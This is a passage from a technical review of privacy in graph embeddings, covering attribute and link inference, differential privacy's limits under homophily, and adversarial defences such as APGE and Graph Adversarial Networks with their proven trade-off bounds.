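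These numbers support the imputation side. Anyone with Pokec's links and ordinary profile fields, plus a labelled sample from the same province, could predict region, gender and age well without an embedding. If Pokec had also published vectors, a successful attack on them would not by itself prove that the vectors caused the leak, and removing S from them would not have protected anyone.

The imputation baseline also depends heavily on the attacker's auxiliary data. Its AUC was around 80 with a matching sample, but only 51 to 54 when the attacker learned from Credit and attacked German. Song and Palanisamy call the attack effective even there, though that is hardly better than chance. They study only homophilic graphs and never attack an embedding, so their results can't show how much embeddings would add in the intermediate cases.

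### Irreducible and excess leakage

In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) address the same dispute for links, studying how much of a private adjacency matrix A an attacker can rebuild from a graph network's hidden vectors H. If the features X are public, they consider the additional leakage I(A;H|X) the relevant quantity, which is the narrow count with links in place of S.

Their measurements include a simple version of the imputation test. On Cora, scoring each pair of papers by the similarity of their features predicted links with an AUC of 0.781. The hidden vectors gave 0.766, and averaging the two scores gave 0.781 again, so the vectors seemed to add nothing. In a network of political blogs, which has no features to compare against, the vectors gave 0.763. On Cora, however, a stronger attack, which searches for a graph that would reproduce the model's observable outputs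 layer by layer, exceeded 0.9. Some of that gain may come from the papers' subjects, which the attack can also use. Still, a tie between two simple attacks is weak evidence that a release is harmless.

Zhou and colleagues use the terms irreducible and excess leakage to analyse their defence, which penalises link information that the model doesn't need for its task. The terms also apply to attributes if irreducible leakage means the information about S that comes with whatever the embedding must preserve, and excess leakage means the rest.

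Suppose an embedding must reveal a useful label Y exactly, and Y agrees with S for 80 per cent of people, with both values of each equally common. Anyone who reads Y from the vectors can guess S with 80 per cent accuracy, so the embedding leaks at least

$$I(S;Y) = 1 + 0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

If an attack on the actual vectors is right 90 per cent of the time, the vectors leak about 0.53 bits. Roughly 0.25 bits of that is excess, which a defence could remove without harming the task. If the task label Y is unrelated to the sensitive attribute S, all of the leakage is excess.

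Hiding a sensitive attribute S is harder when the embedding must support link prediction. An embedding that rebuilds every friendship also reveals each person's friends, so an attacker can guess a person's S from the most common value among their friends or friends of friends. Where those guesses are accurate, no embedding can both rebuild the links perfectly and hide S.

The analogy is limited because links are an input to the model, which can memorise particular ones, whereas it cannot memorise an attribute that the owner removed beforehand. Zhou and colleagues discourage memorisation of links by deleting random ones during training. The excess leakage of a removed attribute comes from correlated features and links that the task does not need.

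One result from the link setting transfers without change, because it is an identity that holds for any three variables:

$$I(S;Z) = I(S;Z\,|\,K) + I(S;K) - I(S;K\,|\,Z)$$

Lowering I(S;Z) therefore need not lower what the vectors add for an attacker who already has K. For example, suppose K and Z are independent fair coin tosses, and S is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Neither alone reveals anything about S, but together they determine it, so I(S;Z) is zero and I(S;Z|K) is one bit. Zhou and colleagues' version of the identity implies the same when A and X are independent, because the unconditional mutual information can then never exceed the additional leakage. They describe it as an upper bound on the additional leakage in that case, but it is a lower bound.

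### Differential privacy

Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy does not prevent attribute inference, and its exact definition helps explain why. In its central form, a trusted curator holds everybody's data and adds noise. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs O,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]$$

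With ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 11 per cent more likely because Anna took part. Many practical versions also allow a small probability δ of exceeding this limit.

Differential privacy limits only what including a person's record adds to what can be inferred about them. If Ben's other friendships make it likely that Anna is a woman, the guarantee doesn't limit that inference, because it can be made without her record. The guarantee also weakens when information about one person is spread over many records. The factor e^ε for one record becomes e^(kε) for a group of k records. With ε = 0.1 and one record for each of the 95 friends of an average Yale student, that is more than 13,000.

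Song and Palanisamy tested this by replacing the target graph with a synthetic one that satisfied differential privacy for whole nodes, including all their links. On Pokec-z, Taipan's average AUC was 74 to 75, compared with 77 to 80 on the original graph, and it hardly changed as ε went from 0.1 to 10. It fell to 66 on Pokec-n and to between 50 and 51, which is chance, on Credit. They take an F1 of 79.5 on Credit as a sign of continuing leakage, but guessing by frequency scores 72 there because one value is so common.

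In the local form nobody trusts the curator. Each person randomises their own data before sending it, and for any two values x and x′ that the person might hold and any report y, the randomiser R must satisfy

$$\Pr[R(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(x')=y]$$

For a yes-or-no attribute, a person can meet this requirement by reporting the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. The table shows how often an attacker would then guess Anna's value correctly by taking a majority vote of her friends' reports, if each friend independently has the same value as Anna with probability 0.8.

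| ε | From Anna's own report | From 4 friends' reports | From 100 friends' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 52% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 51% |

At ε = 1 Anna's own report is quite well protected, but if she has 100 friends, their reports expose her almost completely, even though every report satisfies differential privacy. The noise in the reports is independent and cancels in the vote, while homophily biases them all toward Anna's own attribute value.

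Local noise has a much larger effect on sparse networks with many attributes. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets each user choose a privacy budget from ε to 32ε. Users add noise to their features, but the server sees all the links. To minimise error, a user with a budget below 4.4 reports only one randomly chosen feature, with noise added, out of 1,433 on the Cora dataset.

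He and colleagues tested an attacker that guesses a target's attribute by majority vote over its neighbours' features. On Cora, it was right more than 90 per cent of the time without noise, but fell to nearly random guessing with ε at 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They don't name the attribute or report its majority baseline, so the 90 per cent is hard to interpret, and they didn't test an attacker that learns from known labels. The mechanism should still bring accuracy close to chance, since papers on Cora have about four neighbours each and any given feature is almost never among those reported.

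The model averages features over neighbours several links away, which cancels much of the noise. It classified papers by subject with 62.0, 76.1 and 79.1 per cent accuracy at the three values of ε. These figures measure utility only because a paper's subject is not private. If it were, 76 per cent would be the success rate of an attack by the server on data that satisfy local differential privacy. Adding noise to the features hides them, but the server can still infer a property that is predictable from the links and other people's labels.

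Adding the noise to the finished vectors instead is hard. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks*, consider organisations that train a model together by exchanging node embeddings. In the worst case, changing one record could move a vector from one side of the embedding space to the other, so the noise must be large enough to mask that distance. If all vectors lie within a distance C of the origin, the standard Gaussian formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7C on every coordinate, which is far larger than the length of any vector.

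Guo and colleagues use metric differential privacy, in which the guarantee weakens as the distance between the original vectors grows. Under the basic form of the definition, a released vector is at most e^(εd) times as likely to have come from one original as from another at distance d. At ε = 1, the limit is a factor of 1.1 for originals 0.1 apart and about 20 for originals 3 apart. Neighbouring vectors become hard to tell apart while the broad layout remains, so the protection is weakest for an attribute that separates people into distant regions, a pattern homophily tends to produce.

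## Adversarial Privacy Graph Embedding: a label-aware decoder and a simulated attacker

Adversarial Privacy Graph Embedding (APGE), which Li and colleagues published in 2020, changes the training of a graph autoencoder so that the finished vectors contain less information about S, without adding noise. One part, which they call disentangling, gives the private label to the decoder, so the vectors don't need to contain it. The other part, purging, trains a classifier to predict S from the vectors and adjusts the encoder to make that classifier fail. Li and colleagues also tested each part separately, as APDGE (disentangling) and APPGE (purging). All three models need the true value of S during training, so the method suits an owner who already knows the private attribute and wants to release vectors without it.

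### A decoder that already has the label

The idea comes from image models. In *Adversarial Autoencoders*, Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) trained autoencoders whose codes follow a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian. In one variant the decoder also receives the image's label. For a handwritten digit, the label gives the number, so the code only has to describe the rest, such as the slant of the handwriting.

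APDGE replaces the image encoder with a two-layer graph convolutional network and processes each person in four steps.

1. The network compresses the person's features and neighbourhood into a short code z′, with 16 numbers at Yale and 8 at Rochester.
2. A fully connected layer, the expansion layer, turns z′ into a vector z of 64 numbers, which the owner later releases.
3. The model appends S to z as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the person's value. The result is z⁺.
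4. The decoder uses z⁺ to rebuild the links and to predict the utility attributes.

Training minimises the link loss plus a cross-entropy term for each utility attribute c:

$$L_{\text{recon}} = L_{\text{link}} + \sum_{c} L_{y_c}$$

At Yale, the utility attribute was status and the private attribute was class year. At Rochester, the utility attribute was class year and the private attribute was gender.

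The decoder scores a link by the inner product of two extended vectors, so the effect of the appended label is easy to work out:

$$z_i^+ \cdot z_j^+ = z_i \cdot z_j + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_i = S_j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sharing a value of S adds exactly 1 to the score, which multiplies the predicted odds of a link by e, about 2.7, so the released vectors no longer have to account for that much homophily. But if sharing a class year multiplies the actual odds of friendship by ten, the vectors still have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.7. They do so by placing classmates close together, which reveals the class year.

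Gender homophily is probably weaker than the bonus, so the label makes same-gender links look too likely. The vectors can't correct this by making people of the same gender less similar on average than people of different genders. With two groups of equal size, the average inner product within groups exceeds the average across them by half the squared distance between the group means, which is never negative. The best fit therefore gives both groups the same mean. If the decoder works exactly as Li and colleagues describe, disentangling should hide gender better than class year.

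### What the Gaussian discriminator limits

Giving the decoder the label removes a reason to store S in the code, but it doesn't stop the encoder from storing it anyway. Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) found this with photographs of faces in *Fader Networks*. They gave their decoder attributes such as age or glasses, hoping to change a face by changing the attribute. Without a further constraint, the decoder learned to ignore the attributes because the code already contained them. They solved this by training a classifier on the code and training the encoder to make it fail, which is the same idea as purging.

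In APDGE the only further constraint is a discriminator, a small network that estimates the probability D that a vector is a random draw g from a standard normal distribution and not a code z′ from the encoder. It minimises

$$L_{dc} = -\log D(g) - \log\left(1 - D(z')\right)$$

while the encoder adjusts its codes to raise the same loss. Li and colleagues argue that this forces z′ to contain as little information as possible, and that the encoder will drop S first because the decoder has it already.

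The discriminator compares the distribution of all users' codes with a Gaussian, so it doesn't prevent individual codes from revealing S. Suppose half the users are men and half are women. The encoder could draw the men's first coordinates from the positive half of a standard normal distribution and the women's from the negative half. Together, the coordinates would follow a standard normal distribution exactly, so the discriminator could do no better than guess, but the sign of each coordinate would reveal the user's gender. With six class years, the encoder could divide the distribution into six slices, one for each year.

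The variational autoencoder differs here. Its KL penalty, averaged over the data, has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\left[q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\right]$$

The first part penalises information the code contains about the input, and the second penalises an overall distribution of codes that isn't Gaussian. In *InfoVAE*, Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017) defined a family of objectives that weights these parts separately, and showed that the adversarial autoencoder is the member that doesn't penalise the information.

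APDGE's encoder is also deterministic, so the same person always gets the same code. *Information bottleneck through variational glasses* (2019) notes that the information between input and code then equals the entropy of the code. If all 8,578 Yale users have different codes, each code identifies its owner, which takes about 13 bits, while class year needs at most 2.6. In practice, capacity is limited because the code has only 16 or 8 numbers, which makes it hard for the network to fit in everything it needs for the links and the utility attribute.

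### The simulated attacker

Purging acts on S directly. APPGE drops the label-aware decoder and the discriminator, and adds a softmax classifier that predicts S from the vectors. Over the set V of users whose private label is available, this simulated attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\log \hat y_i(s_i)$$

where ŷ_i(s_i) is the probability it gives to person i's true value. The encoder and decoder minimise

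$$L_{\text{obf}} = L_{\text{recon}} - \lambda L_{\text{att}}$$

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the attacker does worse, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to rebuilding the links and utility attributes. Li and colleagues used λ = 1 for Yale and λ = 10 for Rochester.

APGE combines everything. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Update the attacker several times to lower L_att.
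2. Update the encoder and decoder once to lower L_obf.
3. Update the discriminator several times, on fresh Gaussian draws and current codes, to lower L_dc.
4. Update the encoder once to raise L_dc.

The attacker sees z, not z⁺, because z⁺ contains the label in plain form.

### Results at Yale and Rochester

Li and colleagues compared their models with an ordinary graph autoencoder and with CDSPIA, an older method that deletes or alters the features and links most closely related to S before embedding. The table gives mean accuracy. As before, the attacker is a new neural network trained on the finished vectors.

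| | Yale: links | Yale: status | Yale: attack on class year | Rochester: links | Rochester: class year | Rochester: attack on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.856 | 0.923 | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.953 | 0.781 |
| Editing the graph first (CDSPIA) | 0.824 | 0.920 | 0.896 | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.666 |
| Disentangling (APDGE) | 0.840 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.924 | 0.654 |
| Purging (APPGE) | 0.856 | 0.929 | 0.890 | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.717 |
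| Both (APGE) | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.568 | 0.848 | 0.923 | 0.636 |

On the Yale data, purging alone cut attack accuracy to 0.890, only slightly below the 0.907 from deleting the class-year column. Disentangling alone did better, and combining the two lowered accuracy by 36 points, far more than the sum of their separate reductions.

A likely reason is that each part solves a problem the other leaves. Without the label in the decoder, an encoder that hides class year also loses information needed to predict the links, so the reconstruction loss works against the attacker's loss. When the decoder has the label, the encoder can drop class year with less harm to reconstruction, and the attacker's loss trains it to do so.

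The comparison isn't fair, though, because APDGE and APGE pass each person's data through a 16-number bottleneck at Yale and APPGE doesn't. With purging alone, predictions of Yale's links and status were also as accurate as with no defence, which suggests that λ = 1 was a weak setting and that a larger value would have hidden more.

At Yale, APGE's protection lowered status accuracy by 11 points and macro-F1 by more, from 0.927 to 0.780, so predictions probably worsened most for the rarer kinds of status. The attack still predicted class year far better than a constant guess, with a macro-F1 of 0.579 against at most 0.17.

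At Rochester, gender attacks fell by 14 points, while link prediction lost 1.4 points and class-year prediction lost 3. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with Yale to how closely the private attribute is tied to the useful ones. At Yale, friendships and status both depend heavily on class year, so an attack on ordinary vectors is very accurate. A defence therefore has a lot of information to remove, and removing it also damages the predictions that depend on it. At Rochester, gender has little to do with class year, so hiding gender need not harm class-year prediction.

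That explains the defence's effect on utility better than it explains the remaining leakage. If gender were nearly irrelevant to everything the vectors must preserve, a good defence should bring the attack down to the majority baseline. At Rochester that baseline is between 50 and 61 per cent, so the final attack still scored 3 to 14 points above it. Friends of friends may account for part of that gap.

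Purging added little at Rochester. Disentangling alone lowered the attack's score to 0.654, and adding the attacker's loss lowered it by less than two more points. This fits the prediction that a fixed bonus for a shared label works best where homophily is weak, though the two networks also differed in code size and λ. Against a support vector machine, APGE's advantage over CDSPIA, which edits the graph, was only 0.6 points (0.649 against 0.655). Its larger gain over CDSPIA at Rochester was in utility, with class-year accuracy of 0.923 against 0.862.

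Li and colleagues also rank the methods by a ratio, the average macro-F1 on links and the utility attribute divided by the macro-F1 of the attack. APGE ranks first, with about 1.4 at Yale against the neural network, but embeddings of pure noise would score higher. Random guesses would have an F1 of 0.5 on a balanced set of links and at most 0.17 in the attack on the six class years, so the ratio would be at least 1.5 even if every status prediction were wrong.

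### Other attackers, fewer labels and different settings

A defence trained against one classifier might fail against another. Li and colleagues therefore attacked the finished vectors with six types of classifier: a neural network, a support vector machine, k-nearest neighbours, a random forest, AdaBoost and gradient boosting. They also varied the share of users whose private label the attacker knew, from 10 to 90 per cent. On both networks, every type of attacker had a lower macro-F1 against APGE than against any other method tested.

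This is good evidence that APGE hides more than its rivals, but not that the information is gone. A method can rank first at every setting and still leak, as the Yale figures show. All six attackers also used only the vectors, whereas an attacker who had crawled the network could combine them with the links.

The length of the code z′ and the value of λ control the trade-off between utility and privacy. A longer code improved the predictions of links and status at Yale but made the attack easier. Raising λ from 0 to 100 steadily reduced both utility and attack accuracy. An owner can adjust the trade-off with these settings, but neither guarantees a particular level of protection, so the owner needs to train a new attacker to measure it.

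The expansion layer matters only for utility. When Li and colleagues removed it on the Rochester dataset and released the 8-number codes, link prediction became much worse, but the attack on gender worked about as well as before. The 64 numbers are computed entirely from the 8, so they can't contain any more information about S, but they give the decoder the same information in a more convenient form.

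In the tests of code size and λ, Li and colleagues measured protection as one minus the attack's accuracy. On that scale, an attack that got everyone's gender wrong would count as perfect protection, even though reversing its answers would reveal everyone's gender.

### When the attacker is reliably wrong

Purging's loss has the same flaw. Abadi and Andersen (2016) described it in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, where they trained two networks, Alice and Bob, to exchange messages that a third, Eve, could not read. They decided against maximising Eve's error because if Eve got every bit wrong, it could get every bit right by flipping its output.

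In APGE, the attacker's loss on one person is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the true value. For a yes-or-no attribute, an attacker with no information gives p = 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. If the encoder swaps the positions of the women's and men's vectors, the attacker might give p = 0.01, for a loss of 4.6. With the attacker's loss weighted by λ = 10, the encoder's objective improves by about 39 when the attacker goes from having no information to being confidently wrong. The link loss is much smaller, at 0.69 for a model that gives every pair a probability of one half. So the gradient keeps moving the vectors after the sensitive attribute S is hidden, towards an arrangement that reveals S again with the groups' positions reversed.

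The attacker then relearns, the encoder moves the groups again, and training can cycle without converging. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found this in a toy game with one weight each for the encoder, attacker and task predictor. With the predictor fixed, the weights of the loss-maximising version circled the solution without reaching it. A different form of attacker did converge, so the cycling isn't inevitable.

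Roy and Boddeti also proved a result that locates the problem. For a fixed encoder, the best possible attacker outputs the true conditional probabilities p(s|z). Its average loss is then the conditional entropy H(S|Z), which can't exceed H(S), and the encoder's objective becomes

$$L_{\text{recon}} - \lambda H(S|Z) = L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda I(S;Z) - \lambda H(S)$$

H(S) is constant, so purging against a perfect attacker minimises exactly the mutual information between S and the vectors, and reversing the groups does not help. The flaw appears only because the real attacker gets a few updates per round and lags behind the encoder.

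A weak type of attacker leaves a similar gap even when fully trained. Suppose the attacker can only draw straight boundaries, and the encoder places men near the centre of the space and women in a ring around them. No straight boundary separates the two groups, but a random forest could tell them apart. A fresh attacker handles both problems because it learns from the final vectors and can be of any type.

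### Uniform targets and maximum entropy

The remedy is to train the encoder so that the attacker can only guess at chance, rather than so that it is consistently wrong. Abadi and Andersen did this by penalising the squared difference between the error of their attacker, Eve, and half the message length, so the penalty is zero when Eve gets half the bits wrong. They then trained many new Eves against the finished system as a check.

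Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, had already used a loss of this kind for a different purpose, making image features that work equally well on shop photographs and webcam pictures. Their classifier learns to identify the source of each image. The encoder then minimises the cross-entropy between the classifier's output q and a uniform distribution over the D sources:

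$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{1}{D}\log q_d$$

Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating the attacker, with the other network's weights held fixed. In Roy and Boddeti's version, the encoder learns to maximise the entropy of the attacker's output, which is the same as minimising that output's KL divergence from the uniform distribution. This update needs no private labels, so the encoder can also learn from people whose value of S is unknown.

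The table shows what the encoder minimises for one person under four losses, given the probability the attacker assigns to the true value of a yes-or-no attribute. Lample and colleagues used the flipped-label loss, which rewards the encoder when the attacker predicts the opposite value.

| Encoder's loss | Attacker right (0.99) | Attacker ignorant (0.5) | Attacker wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
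| Maximise the attacker's loss (APGE) | −0.01 | −0.69 | −4.61 |
| Flipped label | 4.61 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Uniform target | 2.31 | 0.69 | 2.31 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Unlike APGE's loss, the flipped-label loss has a lower bound, but it is still lowest when the attacker is reliably wrong. The uniform-target and maximum-entropy losses are lowest when the attacker gives every label equal probability.

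Raising the attacker's loss has another defect when S has more than two values, because the encoder's loss depends only on the probability the attacker gives the true class. Roy and Boddeti's example has three classes, and class 1 is the true one. An attacker that outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 has the same loss as one that outputs a third for each, but its output has an entropy of 1.46 bits rather than 1.58, so it still contains some information about S. This could matter for Yale's six class years.

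Against a perfect attacker, these refinements make no difference. The average entropy of the true conditional probabilities is again H(S|Z), so maximising entropy and maximising the attacker's loss have the same optimum, in which S and Z are as independent as the task allows. The uniform target also favours independence. Both refinements help by changing how training behaves before it reaches the optimum. However, the uniform target fits poorly when the groups differ in size. If 70 per cent of users are men, an attacker without information should output 0.7 and 0.3, so an encoder that aims for 0.5 is aiming for an output that a well-trained attacker will never settle on.

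Roy and Boddeti tested both approaches against fresh attackers, on images and tables instead of graphs. In face photographs, they tried to hide which of five directions the light came from. The attack identified the direction 57 per cent of the time against the loss-maximising method and 40 per cent against maximum entropy, and both methods identified the person 89 per cent of the time. In a synthetic test with four clusters of points, the attack succeeded 70 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively.

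Their other results are less convincing. On the Adult income data, the attack on gender scored 67.7 per cent against the loss-maximising method and 65.5 against maximum entropy, but about two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, so neither attack clearly beat always guessing "male". On the German credit data, Roy and Boddeti report that maximum entropy cut the attack on gender from 80.2 to 72.7 per cent and predicted credit ratings with 86 per cent accuracy. For the same method and data, Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, list 80 per cent for the attack on gender and 72 for credit ratings, which would mean no gain.

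Klein and Nabi's own comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, reports a huge difference between two defences, but one of the figures looks like an error. The task is to reveal which of 20 broad groups an image belongs to and hide its exact class. The attack finds the class 80 per cent of the time against the loss-maximising method and 16 per cent against maximum entropy. The 16 per cent is about as low as it could be, since someone who knows the group can guess the class one time in five. The 80 per cent is the doubtful figure, because anyone who finds the exact class also knows the group, yet the table gives only 74 per cent for the group. The same two numbers, 80 and 74, appear for the same method in their German credit results.

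The attacker must keep up with the encoder, whichever loss the encoder uses. Klein and Nabi attribute existing methods' poor protection to attackers and task predictors learning at different speeds. Their remedy, focal entropy, concentrates on confusing the attacker about similar classes, which at Yale might be neighbouring class years. Lample and colleagues found it critical to start with no weight on the attacker's loss and raise the weight slowly over the first 500,000 updates, because otherwise that loss disrupted the encoder too much.

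Li and colleagues kept the plain loss-maximising form and did not test these alternatives on a graph. Using a uniform target would change only one term of L_obf, and the defence would still depend on a well-trained attacker. *Graph Privacy Funnel* (2025) gives this dependence as a reason to do without an attacker.

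## Graph Adversarial Networks: a minimax game with proven limits

The effect of APGE's simulated attacker was measured but not proved. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Information Obfuscation of Graph Neural Networks*, trained encoders against a similar attacker and proved lower bounds on the accuracy lost by hiding S and on the error rate of any attacker. Their method, Graph Adversarial Networks (GAL), works with any graph neural network. They assume an attacker who intercepts vectors on their way from users to a central server and has no access to the encoder.

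### The attacker's advantage

For a yes-or-no attribute, the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \sup_{f}\,\bigl|\Pr(f(Z)=1\,|\,S=1) - \Pr(f(Z)=1\,|\,S=0)\bigr|$$

where f ranges over the classifiers the attacker could use. Suppose the best one labels 80 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men as women. Its advantage is 0.5. It misses 20 per cent of women and mislabels 30 per cent of men, and those two error rates add up to one minus the advantage. With groups of equal size, it is right 75 per cent of the time.

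A classifier that ignores the vectors has an advantage of zero, however unequal the groups are in size. This isn't true of the measure of the same name that Duddu and colleagues used. If the classifier f can be any function, the advantage equals the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups' vectors. This distance is the largest difference between the groups' probabilities of having a vector in the same region of the space.

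### The game and the reversed gradient

GAL trains an encoder g, a task predictor h and a simulated attacker f on one objective:

$$\min_{g,\,h}\;\max_{f}\;\; \varepsilon_Y(h(Z)) - \lambda\,\varepsilon_S(f(Z))$$

Here ε_Y is the cross-entropy of the task predictions, and ε_S is the cross-entropy of the attacker's guesses. This is APGE's purging objective without the label-aware decoder, so it has the same flaw of rewarding the encoder when the attacker is reliably wrong.

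The attacker has to lower ε_S while the encoder raises it. GAL gets both updates from one backward pass with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attacker. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the backward pass, so the attacker's weights receive the ordinary gradient and the encoder's weights receive the opposite one. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) used this layer in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* to learn features that don't reveal which of two datasets an example came from.

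Suppose a vector has a single coordinate z = 1 and the attacker has a single weight w = 1, so the attacker gives the true value of S the probability sigmoid(wz) = 0.73. The gradient of the attacker's loss is −0.27 for both w and z. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 1.027 and the attacker improves. The reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient for z, so z falls to 0.973, whereas an ordinary update would raise it to 1.027 and make S easier to predict.

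In GAL, λ multiplies the learning rate of this whole branch, so a small λ slows both the attacker and the encoder's response to it. An earlier version of the layer, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), puts λ inside the layer, where it scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder, so the attacker would learn at full speed even when λ is small.

Gradient reversal did well in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019), which compared methods on census records and face photographs. Gradient reversal and Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method were both among the four that hid the attributes best, but at large λ the maximum-entropy method lost much more task accuracy. Roy and Boddeti had presented their method more favourably.

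### The Wasserstein variant

Training against a strong attacker can leave the encoder with no gradient to learn from. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) explains why with an example of two parallel lines, originally for image generators trained against a discriminator. In GAL's terms, suppose the men's vectors are spread evenly along a vertical line segment and the women's along an identical segment at a distance θ to its right. A perfect attacker can tell the groups apart at any distance above 0, so the total variation distance is 1 at θ = 1 and still 1 at θ = 0.01. It drops to 0 only when the segments coincide. Until then, moving them closer doesn't reduce it, so the gradient is zero.

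The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one group's vectors would have to travel to cover the other's, by the most economical route. For the two lines it is simply θ, so every step closer counts. It also has a form that a network can estimate:

$$W_1 = \sup_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\,|\,S=0] - \mathbb{E}[f(Z)\,|\,S=1]\,\bigr|$$

The attacker f now outputs a score instead of a probability, and the condition on f prevents the score from changing faster than the vector does. GAL's Wasserstein variant replaces the attacker's cross-entropy with λ times this gap.

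This also eases a conflict in the original game, whose guarantee assumes a perfect attacker, though such an attacker may give the encoder no gradient. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, the Wasserstein attacker can and should be trained to its optimum, because its gradient only becomes more reliable. To limit the slope of f, GAL clips every weight of the attacker to a fixed range. Arjovsky and colleagues also used clipping, but called it "a clearly terrible way" to enforce the limit. A wide range makes the attacker slow to train, and a narrow one can make the gradients vanish in deep networks.

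On Cora, Liao and colleagues found that the Wasserstein variant had steadier task performance over five runs and hid the sensitive attribute better. But groups can be easy to separate even when the Wasserstein distance between them is small. If the two groups' embeddings are spread identically along parallel lines 0.001 apart, the distance is only 0.001, yet a classifier with its boundary between the lines puts everyone in the correct group.

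### The price of hiding S

The trade-off theorem applies to a yes-or-no task label Y. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' rates of Y = 1. Then

$$\varepsilon_{Y|S=0} + \varepsilon_{Y|S=1} \;\ge\; \delta - C\,W_1 \;\ge\; \delta - 2RC\cdot\mathrm{Adv}$$

The left side is the sum of the task errors in the two groups. R is the maximum length of a vector, and C limits how steeply the task predictor's output can change as the vector changes.

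Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the simplest case, in which the predictions are independent of S. Suppose that 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men subscribe to a newsletter, so δ = 0.6. If the vectors hide gender completely, any predictor that uses only these vectors must predict "subscriber" at the same rate q for both groups. Its error is at least |0.8 − q| among women and at least |q − 0.2| among men, which sum to at least 0.6 for any q. If the groups are the same size, the overall error is therefore at least 0.3.

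Someone who knew only a person's gender could predict subscriptions with 80 per cent accuracy. Predictions from an embedding that hides gender completely can be at most 70 per cent accurate, even if the original data determined subscriptions exactly.

The bound is tight, since an encoder can reach it. It could give a 1 to every subscriber and to three quarters of the men who don't subscribe, and a 0 to everyone else. Eighty per cent of each gender would then have a 1, so the code would reveal nothing about gender. Predicting that only people with a 1 subscribe would be wrong for 60 per cent of men and no women, for an overall error of exactly 0.3.

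The errors can all fall on one group, and overall accuracy can still be high if that group is small. If men were a tenth of the users, the same code would have an overall error of 0.06, even though 60 per cent of men would get a wrong prediction. The theorem's general form for unequal groups multiplies δ by the smaller group's share, which also gives 0.06 here.

The minimum error is lower when the attribute is only partly hidden. If the attacker's advantage is 0.2, the rates of "subscriber" predictions can differ by at most 0.2 between the groups, so the two groups' errors add up to at least 0.4. The version of the bound with R and C can be much weaker. With R = 2 and C = 1, it falls to zero at an advantage of 0.15.

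*Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different penalty, which targets the statistical dependence between the vectors and S. It splits the lost accuracy into an estimation error, which shrinks as training approaches the optimum, and a loss from the constraint itself, which doesn't shrink. If Y has the same rate in both groups, δ is zero and Liao and colleagues' theorem sets no minimum loss of accuracy. The actual loss may still be higher than the theorem's minimum. None of GAL's six experiments has a yes-or-no label for each node, so their results can be consistent with the direction the theorem predicts but can't test its numerical bound.

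### The guarantee against any attacker

If the task predictor and the attacker are both perfect, their losses become conditional entropies, and the encoder minimises H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z). Write H for the value of H(S|Z) at the solution, in bits. Liao and colleagues prove that any attacker then errs with probability

$$\Pr(f(Z)\neq S) \;\ge\; \frac{H}{2\log_2(6/H)}$$

The proof uses a variable E that records whether the attacker's guess is wrong. S has only two values, so the guess and E together determine it. So the uncertainty about S given the guess can't exceed the entropy of E. The guess comes from Z, so it can't contain more information about S than Z does, and this uncertainty is at least H. The entropy of E is therefore at least H, which sets a minimum error rate. The exact minimum has no simple formula, so the last step replaces it with the expression above.

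That last step makes the result very loose. If the embeddings reveal nothing about an evenly split attribute, H is 1 bit and the formula gives 1/(2 log₂ 6), or about 19 per cent. The true error is 50 per cent, because the attacker can only guess at random.

| Uncertainty left about S | Minimum error from the formula | What the best attacker's error can be |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 19% | 50% |
| 0.9 bits | 16% | 32–45% |
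| 0.5 bits | 7% | 11–25% |
| 0.1 bits | 0.8% | 1.3–5% |

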